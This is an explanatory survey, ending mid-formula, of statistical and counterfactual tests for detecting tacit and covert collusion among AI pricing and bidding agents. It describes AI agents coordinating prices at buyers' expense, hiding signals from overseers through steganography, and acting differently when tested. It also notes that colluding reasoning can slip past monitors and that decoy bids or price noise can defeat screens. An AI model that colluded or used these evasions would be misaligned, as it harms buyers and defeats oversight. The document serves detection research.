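# Statistical and counterfactual tests for detecting tacit collusion among AI agents

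## What tacit collusion is and what a test for it must decide

Tacit collusion is coordination that benefits a group of agents at others' expense and that the agents sustain without an explicit agreement or an exchange of messages. The textbook case is a market with few sellers. Each seller sees the others' prices and keeps its own high because it expects a price cut to start a price war, so buyers pay more. Economists developed the idea for firms run by people. Companies now let AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions with little human supervision, set prices and bid for contracts, which raises the question for software too. In simulations, pricing agents have reached high prices that nobody told them to seek.

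A test for tacit collusion is meant to distinguish this coordination from honest behaviour that resembles it. In a statistical test, an analyst computes a number from records such as prices, bids or logs and compares it with what independent agents would have produced. A counterfactual test requires the tester to intervene, for example by forcing one agent to cut its price or replacing its partner with an unfamiliar agent, and then watch what the other agents do.

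### Open agreement, hidden messages, and neither

Tacit collusion need not involve any communication, so the word "collusion" is misleading, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) acknowledge in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*. They think "tacit coordination" would suit lawyers better, but economists keep the older term because the resulting prices and quantities can look like those of a cartel. Such coordination is often lawful among firms run by people. In the United States, plaintiffs have almost always needed evidence of overt communication to convince a court, according to Chassang and Ortner (2022) in *Regulating Collusion*.

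Agents can also collude openly, by discussing their strategy in messages that anyone with access to the channel can read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, rates this as the easiest form of collusion to detect. Covert collusion is harder to detect because the agents coordinate through messages or instructions hidden from whoever oversees them. One way to hide a message is steganography, which conceals it in text or behaviour that looks innocent. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) gives the example of a procurement platform on which agents from competing suppliers submit bids. The agents need to exchange only a few bits, which they encode by a shared convention in the phrasing of a bid, its timing or the order of queries, so the platform's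 operator sees only well-formed bids.

Which tests can work depends on whether the collusion is tacit or covert. A secret code can be detected because the exact form of a message matters only to the agent that holds the key. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, built a test on this fact and tried it in a simulated market where one seller used the first letter of its messages to tell the other whether to keep or lower its price. In another condition of the same market, a joint reward drove the collusion and the messages were neutral. Denamganaï says the test cannot detect this collusion because there is no code to find. A good result against covert collusion is therefore weak evidence that a method would detect tacit collusion.

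The border between them is not always sharp. Reid and colleagues count bid amounts and timing among the possible carriers of a hidden signal, so a price can be both an ordinary commercial act and a message. The cases differ in why the rival responds. No hidden channel is involved if it responds because a lower price takes its customers, but the collusion is covert if it responds because the last digit of the price has a meaning that the two agents share and the overseer doesn't know.

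The definition also requires that coordination come "at others' expense", so a tester who has shown that agents coordinate must still show who loses by it. Chassang and Ortner point to settings in which a buyer deals repeatedly with the same group of suppliers, and rewards and punishments raise the quality of what they deliver. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists separating beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion as an open problem.

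### A game with two sellers

In a small example game, two sellers, A and B, each set either a high or a low price in every round. If both set a high price, each earns 10. If both set a low price, each earns 5. If one sets a low price and the other a high price, the low-priced seller earns 15 and the other earns 2.

If the game is played once, each seller earns more by pricing low, whatever its rival does. Against a rival that prices high, a seller earns 15 by pricing low and 10 by pricing high. Against a rival that prices low, it earns 5 by pricing low and 2 by pricing high. Both therefore price low and earn 5, although each would earn 10 if both priced high. The pair of low prices is a Nash equilibrium because neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) uses the term "competitive prices" for prices at or near this equilibrium. These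 are the competitive benchmark, the prices to expect if each seller pursued its own interest independently. Any price above the benchmark is supracompetitive.

Repetition changes the answer. Suppose each seller follows a rule that economists call a grim trigger: price high as long as nobody has ever undercut, and price low for ever after the first undercut. How much a seller cares about later rounds depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that states what one unit of profit in the next round is worth now. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

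10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns 15 at once and 5 in every later round, which comes to

15 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 10δ, so δ ≥ 0.5. The undercutter gains 5 once and loses 5 in every later round, so undercutting is no longer profitable when the later rounds together have at least as much weight as the present one. With δ = 0.9, keeping the high price is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 60. With δ = 0.3, keeping the high price is worth about 14.3 and undercutting about 17.1, so the high price collapses.

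The threat must also be credible. It is credible in this example because, once both sellers price low, a seller that went back to the high price alone would earn 2 instead of 5.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same threshold of one half from a harsher market, in which the undercutter takes every customer and the price war then wipes out all profit. With n sellers, their threshold is 1 − 1/n, or about 0.67 for three. If δ only reflects the interest rate, a δ of one half means an interest rate of 100 per cent per round, so the δ of a seller who reprices every day is easily above that threshold.

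Passing the threshold makes high prices sustainable but does not guarantee them. Pricing low forever is also an equilibrium for the two sellers, whatever their discount factor, and Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. The game also makes collusion look easier than it is, because it offers only one high price. Real sellers have many to choose from and must settle on one without talking. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives this difficulty as one reason economists have thought tacit collusion hard to achieve.

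### Why high prices do not settle the matter

Suppose A and B have both priced high for a thousand rounds. They may be following grim-trigger strategies, or they may share a hidden code. The tester may also have the payoffs wrong, so that the high price is the competitive one. Chassang and Ortner recall the Diamond paradox (1971), which shows that if consumers must spend something to search for a better offer, every firm may charge the monopoly price in a one-shot equilibrium, however many firms there are.

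Another explanation applies only to learning software. Q-learning, the algorithm in most simulations of this subject, keeps a table estimating how much each price will earn in the long run, given the previous round's prices, and it updates the estimate for a price only when it charges that price. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that such learners can lock in a high price by accident. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and all sellers happen to charge the high price throughout the period of experimentation. The estimate for the high price rises while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero, so each seller keeps choosing the high price after experimentation ends. In the game above, neither seller would have discovered that undercutting earns 15. The proof shows that this outcome has a positive probability but gives only a lower bound on it. By the same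 argument, sellers can also get locked into the competitive price whenever that price yields some profit.

Researchers disagree about whether such a lock-in counts as collusion. The economist Joseph Harrington reserves the word for strategies that reward firms for keeping prices up and punish them for deviating. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accordingly distinguish genuine from spurious collusion and note that algorithms sometimes reach supracompetitive prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) instead applies "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive outcome. Buyers pay the same whether or not punishment supports the price, so an authority concerned with harm has reason to look for both kinds of outcome. However, Chica and colleagues warn that tests for punishment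 can miss a price that no punishment supports.

Similar actions are no more reliable than high prices as evidence of collusion. When a cost rises for all sellers, their prices rise together even under perfect competition. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that each treat the rival's price as an outside process and never learn the rival's strategy. It concludes that even coordinated price increases to collusive levels need support from other evidence, such as information about the algorithm itself.

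### Null hypothesis, errors and scores

In a statistical test, the tester tries to reject a null hypothesis, here an account of honest behaviour. The alternative hypothesis is the explanation that remains if the null is rejected. For A and B, the null might be that each chooses the price that earns it the most in the current round, given what the other does, which is how Chassang and Ortner define a competitive firm. A long run of high prices contradicts this null if the payoffs are as stated.

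Rejecting the null hypothesis that firms maximise current profit does not establish collusion. A firm may fail to maximise current profit because it misjudges its rivals, makes mistakes, or sells at a low price now to gain experience that will lower its production costs later. A tester can respond by widening the null to include every plausible explanation other than collusion. Chassang and Ortner call tests of this kind "safe", because competitive firms pass with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate, whatever the economic environment. However, a wide null will also include the behaviour of some colluding firms, so the test will miss them.

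Two rates measure how well a test does. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Power is the share of collusive cases that it flags, and machine-learning papers call the same quantity recall. Suppose a tester scores 200 simulated markets, having built 100 of them to be collusive and 100 to be honest:

| Suspicion score | Collusive markets | Honest markets |
|---|---|---|
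| High | 60 | 10 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 |
| Low | 10 | 60 |

If the tester flags only the high scores, power is 60 per cent and the false-positive rate is 10 per cent. Flagging the middle scores as well raises power to 90 per cent and the false-positive rate to 40 per cent. Lowering the threshold therefore misses fewer collusive markets but wrongly flags more competitive ones. The share of flagged markets that are collusive also depends on how common collusion is.

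AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, makes the comparison without a threshold. It is the probability that a random collusive case scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half. The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The collusive market scores higher in 7,200 of them and ties in 2,100, so the AUROC is (7,200 + 1,050)/10,000 = 0.825. Random guessing would give 0.5. Some papers report only the part above chance. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) reports that a detector that needs no labelled examples achieves 85 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of detectors that do. If the detectors that need labelled examples scored 0.825, as in the table, the one that doesn't would score 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.325, or about 0.78.

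A useless test can look good if it is judged only by its false-positive rate or only by its power. Denamganaï ran two monitors on 50 simulated markets, some honest and some with covert collusion or collusion through a joint reward. The monitor that read only one seller's messages never flagged a market, so it had a perfect false-positive rate but no power. The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged 9 of the 10 honest markets.

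### What the tester can see

The possible tests depend on what the tester can access. At a minimum, the tester has market data (prices, quantities, and winning and losing bids), which a competition authority can often collect without the sellers' help. These data permit screens, which are easily computed statistics that select cases for closer investigation.

Full action logs add every action of every agent, when it happened, and what the agent knew at the time. A tester can use them to measure dependence, which is how much one agent's action reveals about another's after accounting for costs and demand. Logs also allow regret audits, which compute how much an agent could have gained by consistently acting differently. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes an audit for pricing algorithms and calls the honest explanation "plausible non-collusion". Logs are often incomplete,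 and a tester who has traces from only some of the agents can measure dependence only among those agents.

Where the agents are language models, the logs may include their written reasoning. Reid and colleagues expect that monitoring this reasoning could expose tacit collusion, and in their worked example it does. However, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports experiments in which pricing agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 were steered towards extreme collusion or strong competition. Another language model analysed the meaning of the agents' reasoning and could not tell the two apart, so reasoning that shows no sign of collusion is weak evidence that agents are not colluding.

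A tester who can rerun the agents can also run counterfactual tests. With copies of A and B, the tester can make A price low once and record whether B retaliates (a forced deviation). The tester can replace B with an agent that shares no history or private instructions with A (a partner swap), or leave B in place and change only what A learns about B's identity (an identity swap). The tester can also plant a situation in which collusion is possible and tempting, and record whether the agents collude (a honeypot). All of these tests assume that agents behave the same way under test as they do in the market. Chassang and Ortner cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning, because the cars' software kept emissions low in the test environment but not on the road.

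An auditor with access to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes its input, can use activation probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise signs of collusion in those numbers. Simple algorithms need no probe. Chica and colleagues state their lock-in conditions as inequalities on the learned table, which an auditor could in principle check directly. Large models involve more restrictive conditions. For example, the detector in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* requires all agents in a run to be instances of the same model and honest agents to share a role.

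An organisation that runs every agent in a system can have all four kinds of access. In a marketplace shared by rival companies, no company can inspect another's models, and the operator may see only the traces the agents leave. Incentives make this worse, because a company usually profits when its agent colludes, while buyers bear the cost. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplace rules to require companies to monitor their own agents and share what they find.

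## Screening prices and bids: structural breaks, low variance and suspicious bid patterns

Economists developed most screens for human cartels, whose members had usually agreed explicitly to collude. The screens' record is therefore only indirect evidence of how well they detect tacit collusion between AI agents. The main exception is a study of pricing software at German petrol stations, which used a test for structural breaks.

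### Finding a break when nobody knows the date

A structural break is a lasting change, at some date, in the process that generates a series. If two sellers begin to collude in June, their prices should rise from June onwards by more than costs and demand can explain. To look for such a change, an analyst first fits one equation to the whole series:

price = a + b × cost + c × demand + error.

Here b is the pass-through, the part of a one-euro rise in cost that reaches the price. The errors, squared and added up, measure how badly the equation fits. The analyst then picks a candidate date, fits the equation separately to the weeks before and after it, and adds up the squared errors again. Two equations always fit at least as well as one, so what matters is the size of the improvement. The F-statistic measures it:

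F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)].

S is the sum of squared errors from the single equation, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate equations, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of weeks. Suppose there are 106 weeks of prices and three coefficients, with S = 112 and S₁ + S₂ = 100. Using separate equations reduces the sum of squared errors by 12, so F = (12/3) ÷ (100/100) = 4.

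If the analyst chose the date in advance, perhaps because both sellers installed new software that week, flagging a break only when F exceeds about 2.7 keeps the false-positive rate at 5 per cent. An F of 4 is well above that threshold.

The date of the break is usually unknown, so the analyst computes F for every week except those near the two ends, where one side has too few observations, and keeps the largest value. This is the Quandt likelihood ratio test. The largest of many statistics tends to be high even when nothing has changed. With ten independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Neighbouring weeks share almost all their data, so their statistics are far from independent and the true false-alarm rate is lower than this formula implies. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural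 Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives thresholds that allow for the search. For three coefficients, with the first and last 15 per cent of weeks left out, the threshold is about 4.7. An F of 4 is therefore good evidence of a break at a date chosen in advance but weak evidence of one found by searching.

The coefficients give some idea of what changed. If a rises and b stays the same, the margin is wider at every level of cost. If b falls, prices follow costs less closely. Either change could mark the start of collusion, but a merger, a new tax or a cost the analyst left out of the equation could produce the same break.

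### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used structural breaks more modestly, to find out when petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms. Firms rarely disclose this, as the same team explained in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), but their prices are public. Since 2013 German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit. The authorities introduced this rule partly because they feared tacit collusion, but pricing algorithms can also use the data to track rivals' prices.

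*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study written shortly before its publication, describes the procedure. The team tracked four markers of algorithmic pricing at each station: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to a competitor's change, the response to crude-oil shocks and the response to local weather. For each marker, they took the week with the highest F-statistic as the best candidate for a break. A single marker can break for many reasons, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four broke within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this condition. Most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available.

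The timing is stronger evidence than the 20 per cent, because random dates would not bunch in one summer. Every series has a week with the highest F-statistic, even if nothing happened in it. If four such weeks fell at random and independently over three years, at least two would lie within four weeks of each other at about 27 per cent of stations. A rule without the significance threshold could therefore classify stations as adopters from noise alone.

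Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, so identifying the adopters is not enough to measure the software's effect on margins. A well-managed station, for example, might have raised its margin anyway. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, a quantity that influences adoption and should affect margins only through adoption. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, reasoning that headquarters may subsidise it or train staff to use it. The method fails if headquarters changed something else about pricing at the same time. This is a real possibility, since brands do set pricing policy for whole chains. Shell, for example, introduced a price-matching policy in 2015.

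Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average. The differences between markets are more informative:

| Market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40 per cent increase |

The software did not help stations with no local competitor, or stations that were the only adopter in a market of two or three. Better demand forecasting alone should have helped both, so the results suggest that the software weakened competition between stations that used it.

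The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. A January 2021 draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), used three markers instead of four, classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and estimated that duopoly margins rose by 38 per cent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still quotes the 28 per cent estimate from a 2020 draft. For markets of two or three stations, Reid and colleagues give roughly 36 per cent, and Ershov gave 30 per cent in a 2024 webinar for the marketing institute MSI.

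The 2021 draft found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a duopoly had adopted pricing algorithms, as one would expect if the algorithms needed time to learn to collude. After adoption, a station was also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, while its response to price rises did not change. A station has little to gain from undercutting if it expects an immediate response, so this behaviour resembles the punishment that sustains tacit collusion.

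Prompt price-matching has explanations other than collusion. The 2021 draft cites a model in which firms compete by choosing pricing algorithms and prices rise without collusion. Nor does anyone outside the industry know whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, one supplier may have set prices for both, which is a different problem from two independent algorithms learning to coordinate. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software for this reason, and they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm in the study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* goes too far when it treats the margins as a strong sign that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. The structural breaks show when stations adopted the software and the margins show softer competition, but someone would have to test the algorithms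 themselves to establish that a threat of retaliation kept margins up.

### Prices that move too little

The variance screen flags unusually steady prices. A cartel has reason to avoid frequent price changes, because its members must agree on each new price and may mistake an honest adjustment for cheating. They may prefer to absorb small cost changes, so collusive prices would be higher and steadier than competitive ones.

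Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2006), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, checked whether prices vary less under collusion by studying a known conspiracy among firms that sold frozen perch to the US military. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 per cent and the standard deviation rose by more than 200 per cent.

The screen usually divides the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, which can be compared between cheap and expensive goods. Suppose a seller charges 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0 over five weeks. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the coefficient is 0.7 per cent. A second seller's prices are 8.0, 9.5, 8.5, 7.5 and 8.5, with a mean of 8.4, a standard deviation of 0.74 and a coefficient of 8.8 per cent. In the perch case, the standard deviation at least tripled while the mean fell to 84 per cent of its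 old level, so the coefficient rose by a factor of at least 3/0.84, or about 3.6.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then screened petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, for clusters with unusually low price variation and found none. In practice, an authority would also have to compare neighbouring markets, because it rarely has a collapse to study. The comparison is fair only if costs varied about as much in each market. A seller with a fixed-price supply contract has steady costs, so its steady prices are not a sign of collusion.

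The length of the observation window also affects measured price variance. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) cites evidence from the Italian petrol market that rare but large price changes can help sellers coordinate. Such prices may look flat over a month but variable over a year, even if the sellers' conduct is the same throughout.

Some supracompetitive prices vary a lot. In an Edgeworth cycle, sellers undercut one another in small steps until one of them jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. If the competitive price is 1 and sellers cycle through 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the average price is four times the competitive price, but the coefficient of variation is 40 per cent, so a low-variance screen would not flag the market.

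### Bids that leave money on the table

In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) developed a screen that requires much weaker assumptions about costs. They studied Japanese procurement auctions, in which the lowest bid wins. For every bid, they calculated the distance to the lowest rival bid as a fraction of the maximum price the buyer would accept. They found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bids.

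A cartel can easily produce such a gap because it has already chosen the winner, and the other members bid high enough to be sure of losing. A competitive firm that won by such a gap would have given up profit, since it could have asked for more and still won.

Suppose a firm wins 100 contracts at a price of 100 each, and the records show that it would have lost only one of them had every bid been 2 per cent higher. Its revenue would have risen from 10,000 to 99 × 102 = 10,098, so the higher bids would have been more profitable even if the work cost nothing. If each contract costs 90 to fulfil, profit would have risen from 1,000 to 99 × 12 = 1,188. Higher costs increase the gain from raising bids, because the firm gives up less profit on each lost contract. In general, raising every bid by a fraction r increases profit, whatever the work costs, if the firm loses less than r/(1 + r) of its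 contracts as a result, which is 1.96 per cent for r = 0.02.

The auditor can use this screen without knowing the firm's costs or everything the firm knows about its rivals. This makes it close to the "safe" tests that Chassang and Ortner recommend, and it shares the weakness they describe, which is that many cartels will pass. An auditor can catch more of them by assuming more. For example, if margins in the industry never exceed 20 per cent of the bid, the same 2 per cent increase is profitable whenever the firm would lose less than 0.02/0.22, or 9.1 per cent, of its contracts.

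One isolated winning bid is not evidence of collusion, because bidders don't see one another's bids and sometimes guess wrong. Even 100 contracts are too few in the example above. If a firm would truly lose 3 per cent of its contracts by bidding 2 per cent higher, it has no clear reason to raise its bids. Yet in a sample of 100 contracts, there is about a one in five chance that it would appear to lose one or none. With 1,000 contracts, the chance that it would appear to lose ten or fewer is below one in a thousand.

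A cartel that knows about the screen can evade it by placing one losing bid just above the winner's, which software can do easily. Other screens measure how bids move together after controlling for costs, and a single decoy bid may not change that relationship.

Bidding agents that have not colluded can also fail the screen. An agent told to bid its cost plus 10 per cent ignores its rivals and may leave large gaps between bids for years. An agent that has only begun to learn the market, or one that always bids in round thousands, may do the same.

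### Screens on software agents

Break tests work only if the data include a competitive period to compare with the collusive one. If two agents learned to collude in a simulator and did so from their first day on the market, their prices would show no break. Even if they competed for the first few weeks, the test could miss the change because it does not search for breaks near the ends of the series. The analyst would then need comparable markets without such agents, and these become scarce as more firms adopt agents.

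A test for structural breaks is just as likely to flag sellers that are not colluding. When a supplier updates the model behind many sellers' agents, all of them may change their pricing on the same day without coordination. A change in the law can have the same effect. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* models German rules that let petrol stations raise prices only once a day, at noon. Introducing such a rule would probably cause a break in every station's number of daily price changes, one of the four markers in the petrol study.

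A marketplace operator that logs model updates knows their dates in advance, so it can use the lower threshold for a known date. It can also use the comparison from the German study. If margins rise after an update even where a seller has no competitors, the new model probably just prices differently. If they rise only where several competing sellers received the update, the operator has a reason to investigate.

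Price variance is harder to interpret when software sets the prices than when a human cartel does. Learning algorithms explore by experimenting with prices, which can account for much of the variation. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski et al., 2025) observes that most simulation studies start with random prices and reduce the randomness until prices hardly fluctuate. This steadiness comes from the exploration schedule, so an algorithm that settles on the competitive price will look as steady as one that settles on a collusive price. A company could also easily evade a low-variance screen by adding a little random noise to a collusive price.

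### Comparing whole price distributions

Carissimo and colleagues propose a test that takes exploration into account. They argue that the companies that configure pricing algorithms are themselves playing a game, in which each chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate (how often the algorithm tries a random price) and a discount factor. If each company chooses the settings that earn it the most, given the other's choice, nobody has colluded. If the two depart from those settings to raise their joint profit, Carissimo and colleagues call this orchestration and regard it as explicit collusion between the designers. Their test is therefore aimed at explicit rather than tacit collusion, although the prices could look the same.

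To find out what uncoordinated designers would choose, Carissimo and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with seven possible prices, 0 to 6, and no production costs. The seller with the lower price took the whole market, and equal prices split it. Each designer could choose from ten values for each of the three settings, which gave 1,000 options per designer and a million combinations for the pair. They ran each combination 40 times for 40,000 rounds and found a single Nash equilibrium, in which both designers chose an exploration rate of about 0.28. Prices at this equilibrium were noisy and on average only slightly above the competitive level. The combinations that were best for the two designers jointly gave the two sellers very different settings.

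The null hypothesis is that the observed sellers use the equilibrium settings. The procedure first checks whether the prices are noisy, then whether the two sellers' prices have similar distributions, and finally whether the average price is near the bottom of the price range. It rejects the null if any check fails.

They suggest comparing the distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every price, the test calculates the share of rounds in which each seller charged that price or less, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. Suppose seller A charged 2 or less in 60 per cent of 200 rounds, seller B did so in 42 per cent, and the gap is smaller at every other price. The statistic is 0.18. This exceeds the usual 5 per cent threshold for two samples of 200, which is 1.36 × √(2/200) = 0.136, so the difference is statistically significant. An analyst can also compare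 each seller's prices with simulated prices from the equilibrium or from a collusive pair.

The threshold assumes that successive prices are independent, which is untrue when sellers react to each other's last price, so the real false-positive rate may well be above 5 per cent. The threshold also falls as records get longer. With 40,000 rounds it is about 0.01, so a difference far too small to matter to any buyer would count as significant.

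A rejection can also have several explanations. Carissimo and colleagues list competitive pricing as one possible explanation for prices without noise, so two sellers that keep their prices fixed at the competitive level would fail the test. Honest sellers with different costs might also fail, because their price distributions would differ. A company that kept its supplier's default settings out of inattention would also depart from the equilibrium.

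The test ignores the order of prices, so randomly shuffling one seller's record removes any pattern of retaliation but leaves the statistic unchanged. Every screen that uses only marginal distributions has this limitation, and tests of one agent's prices can provably miss coordination entirely.

Carissimo and colleagues present the procedure as a sketch and concede that a Q-learning duopoly is unlikely in a real market. They say its greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms companies actually use. The benchmark would be even harder to compute for agents built on language models, because there is no short list of prompt and model version settings to search.

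### What a flag is good for

Unusual price patterns are rarely enough to win a collusion case in an American court, but Chassang and Ortner describe how plaintiffs have sometimes used such circumstantial evidence to persuade a court to order discovery. At that stage plaintiffs gain access to a company's private documents, where they can look for proof of an agreement. The Nasdaq litigation of the 1990s worked this way, building on research by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, who had noticed that dealers in many large stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. In 2007 the Supreme Court made this harder in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, which requires plausible evidence of an agreement, beyond parallel conduct, before discovery can begin. Chassang and Ortner believe that good screens could still meet that standard.

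When agents collude tacitly, discovery may turn up no incriminating messages because none exist. It could still produce the software, logs and update dates that an investigator needs to rerun the agents and see how they respond to a price cut.

Reid and colleagues propose that the operator of a shared marketplace monitor the population of agents for synchronised price moves, mutually reinforcing sequences of bids and correlated responses in supply or demand. A match can trigger a circuit breaker that automatically suspends the agents from trading. The proposal gives no thresholds or error rates for these patterns. A false positive does much more harm if it leads to suspension than if it leads to a closer look at the logs. An operator that wants an automatic response would do better to remove the effects of shared costs and demand from the prices first, and to have a flag trigger an investigation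 before any suspension.

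## Measuring dependence between agents' actions: correlation and mutual information

Tests of dependence measure how one seller's prices relate to other sellers' prices, which a screen on a single seller's prices does not. The analyst therefore has to match the actions of at least two agents round by round.

### Residual correlation

*Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) tested whether firms' bids were independent, using road contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas in the 1990s. The contracts were for seal coating, a cheap treatment that extends the life of a road, and the lowest bid won. In the paper's model of honest bidding, each firm's estimate of its own cost includes a private part that is unrelated to the private parts of other firms' estimates. Bids should therefore be independent once the analyst has accounted for everything the firms publicly know about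 one another's costs. This property, called conditional independence, is the null hypothesis.

To test it, they divided each bid by an engineer's estimate of what the job should cost. They then used a regression to predict this ratio from the firm's distance to the site, how much of its capacity was already in use, how much of its past work it had done in that state, the distance of its nearest rival and the spare capacity of its least busy rival. The residual is the part of the bid that the regression leaves unexplained. For each pair of firms, they calculated the correlation r between the residuals in the n auctions where both had bid, and converted it with Fisher's formula:

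z = √(n − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

Firms 2 and 4 met in 67 auctions, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.52. In the formula for z, the square root of 67 − 3 is 8 and the logarithmic part is −0.58, so z is about −4.6. If the bids were independent, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time.

Four of the 23 pairs that had met at least four times failed the test, compared with about one expected by chance. Bajari and Ye set three aside because the firms rarely met and worked in different submarkets. They took the fourth pair, firms 2 and 4, more seriously. Phantom bids, which a cartel member submits to give the appearance of competition, would be expected to produce a negative correlation because one firm bids low to win when the other bids high to lose.

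The regression may also have produced the negative correlation. It included a separate constant for every auction, which forces the residuals in each auction to sum to zero, so if one firm's residual is positive, the others must be negative on average. With three bidders, the most common number in these data, independent errors of equal variance would give any two residuals a correlation of −0.5. All four pairs that failed had negative correlations, and the result for firms 2 and 4 is close to −0.5, so zero is a poor benchmark for these pairs. An analyst who removes auction averages should simulate honest bidders, put their bids through the same regression and compare the resulting correlations with the observed ones.

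Missing information can cause false alarms too. The team's early regressions left out each firm's past work in the state, and many pairs failed the test. The team described the pattern to contractors, who immediately explained that familiarity with a state's regulations matters, and then added the variable. The team also imagines two firms that always get a quote from the same subcontractor while a third does not. If the analyst doesn't know about the quote, the two firms' residuals will move together. The residuals of two honest pricing agents that buy the same demand forecast would move together for the same reason.

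According to *Missing Bids*, the test also relies on "independent private values", meaning that what one firm privately knows about its costs has no bearing on another firm's costs. If bidders are instead all guessing how badly the same road has deteriorated, honest bids can be related for reasons that no public record captures.

Bajari and Ye's second test was whether a firm's bids depend on who its rivals are, after allowing for the rivals' costs. Firms 2 and 5 failed it. The owner of firm 2 had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and the owner of firm 5 had paid a fine for rigging bids with him. The analysis still favoured competition, because collusion would have implied profit margins that two industry experts found implausible.

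A careful cartel can pass both tests. In Bajari and Ye's example, every firm in the market belongs to the cartel, and each calculates its competitive bid and multiplies it by 1.1. Buyers pay 10 per cent more, but the residuals are as independent as before.

### Mutual information

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose seller A charges 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and seller B charges 8 when A charges 2 and 5 otherwise. A's price determines B's price exactly, yet the correlation between them is zero. Mutual information measures dependence of any shape. It is the number of bits that one agent's action reveals about another's:

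I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here p(x, y) is the share of rounds in which A does x while B does y, p(x) and p(y) are the shares for each agent taken alone, and the sum runs over all pairs of actions. The fraction is how often a pair of actions occurs, divided by how often it would occur if the agents were independent. Mutual information is zero if the agents are independent and positive otherwise.

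Consider two sellers that each price high half the time and choose the same price in 80 per cent of rounds:

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A prices low | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the sellers' actions were independent, every cell would contain 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.542 − 0.264, or 0.278 bits. It would be one bit if the sellers always agreed or always disagreed.

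Honest sellers can produce the same table. Suppose a public forecast predicts high demand in half of the rounds, and each seller independently follows it with probability q, pricing high when the forecast is high and low when it is low. The sellers agree if both follow the forecast or both go against it, so agreement in 80 per cent of rounds requires q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8, which gives q ≈ 0.887. The mutual information between their prices is again 0.278 bits, although neither seller needs to know that the other exists.

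To separate the two cases, the analyst calculates the mutual information separately for each value of the public signal Z and takes the average, weighted by how often each value occurs. This is the conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) I(X; Y | Z = z).

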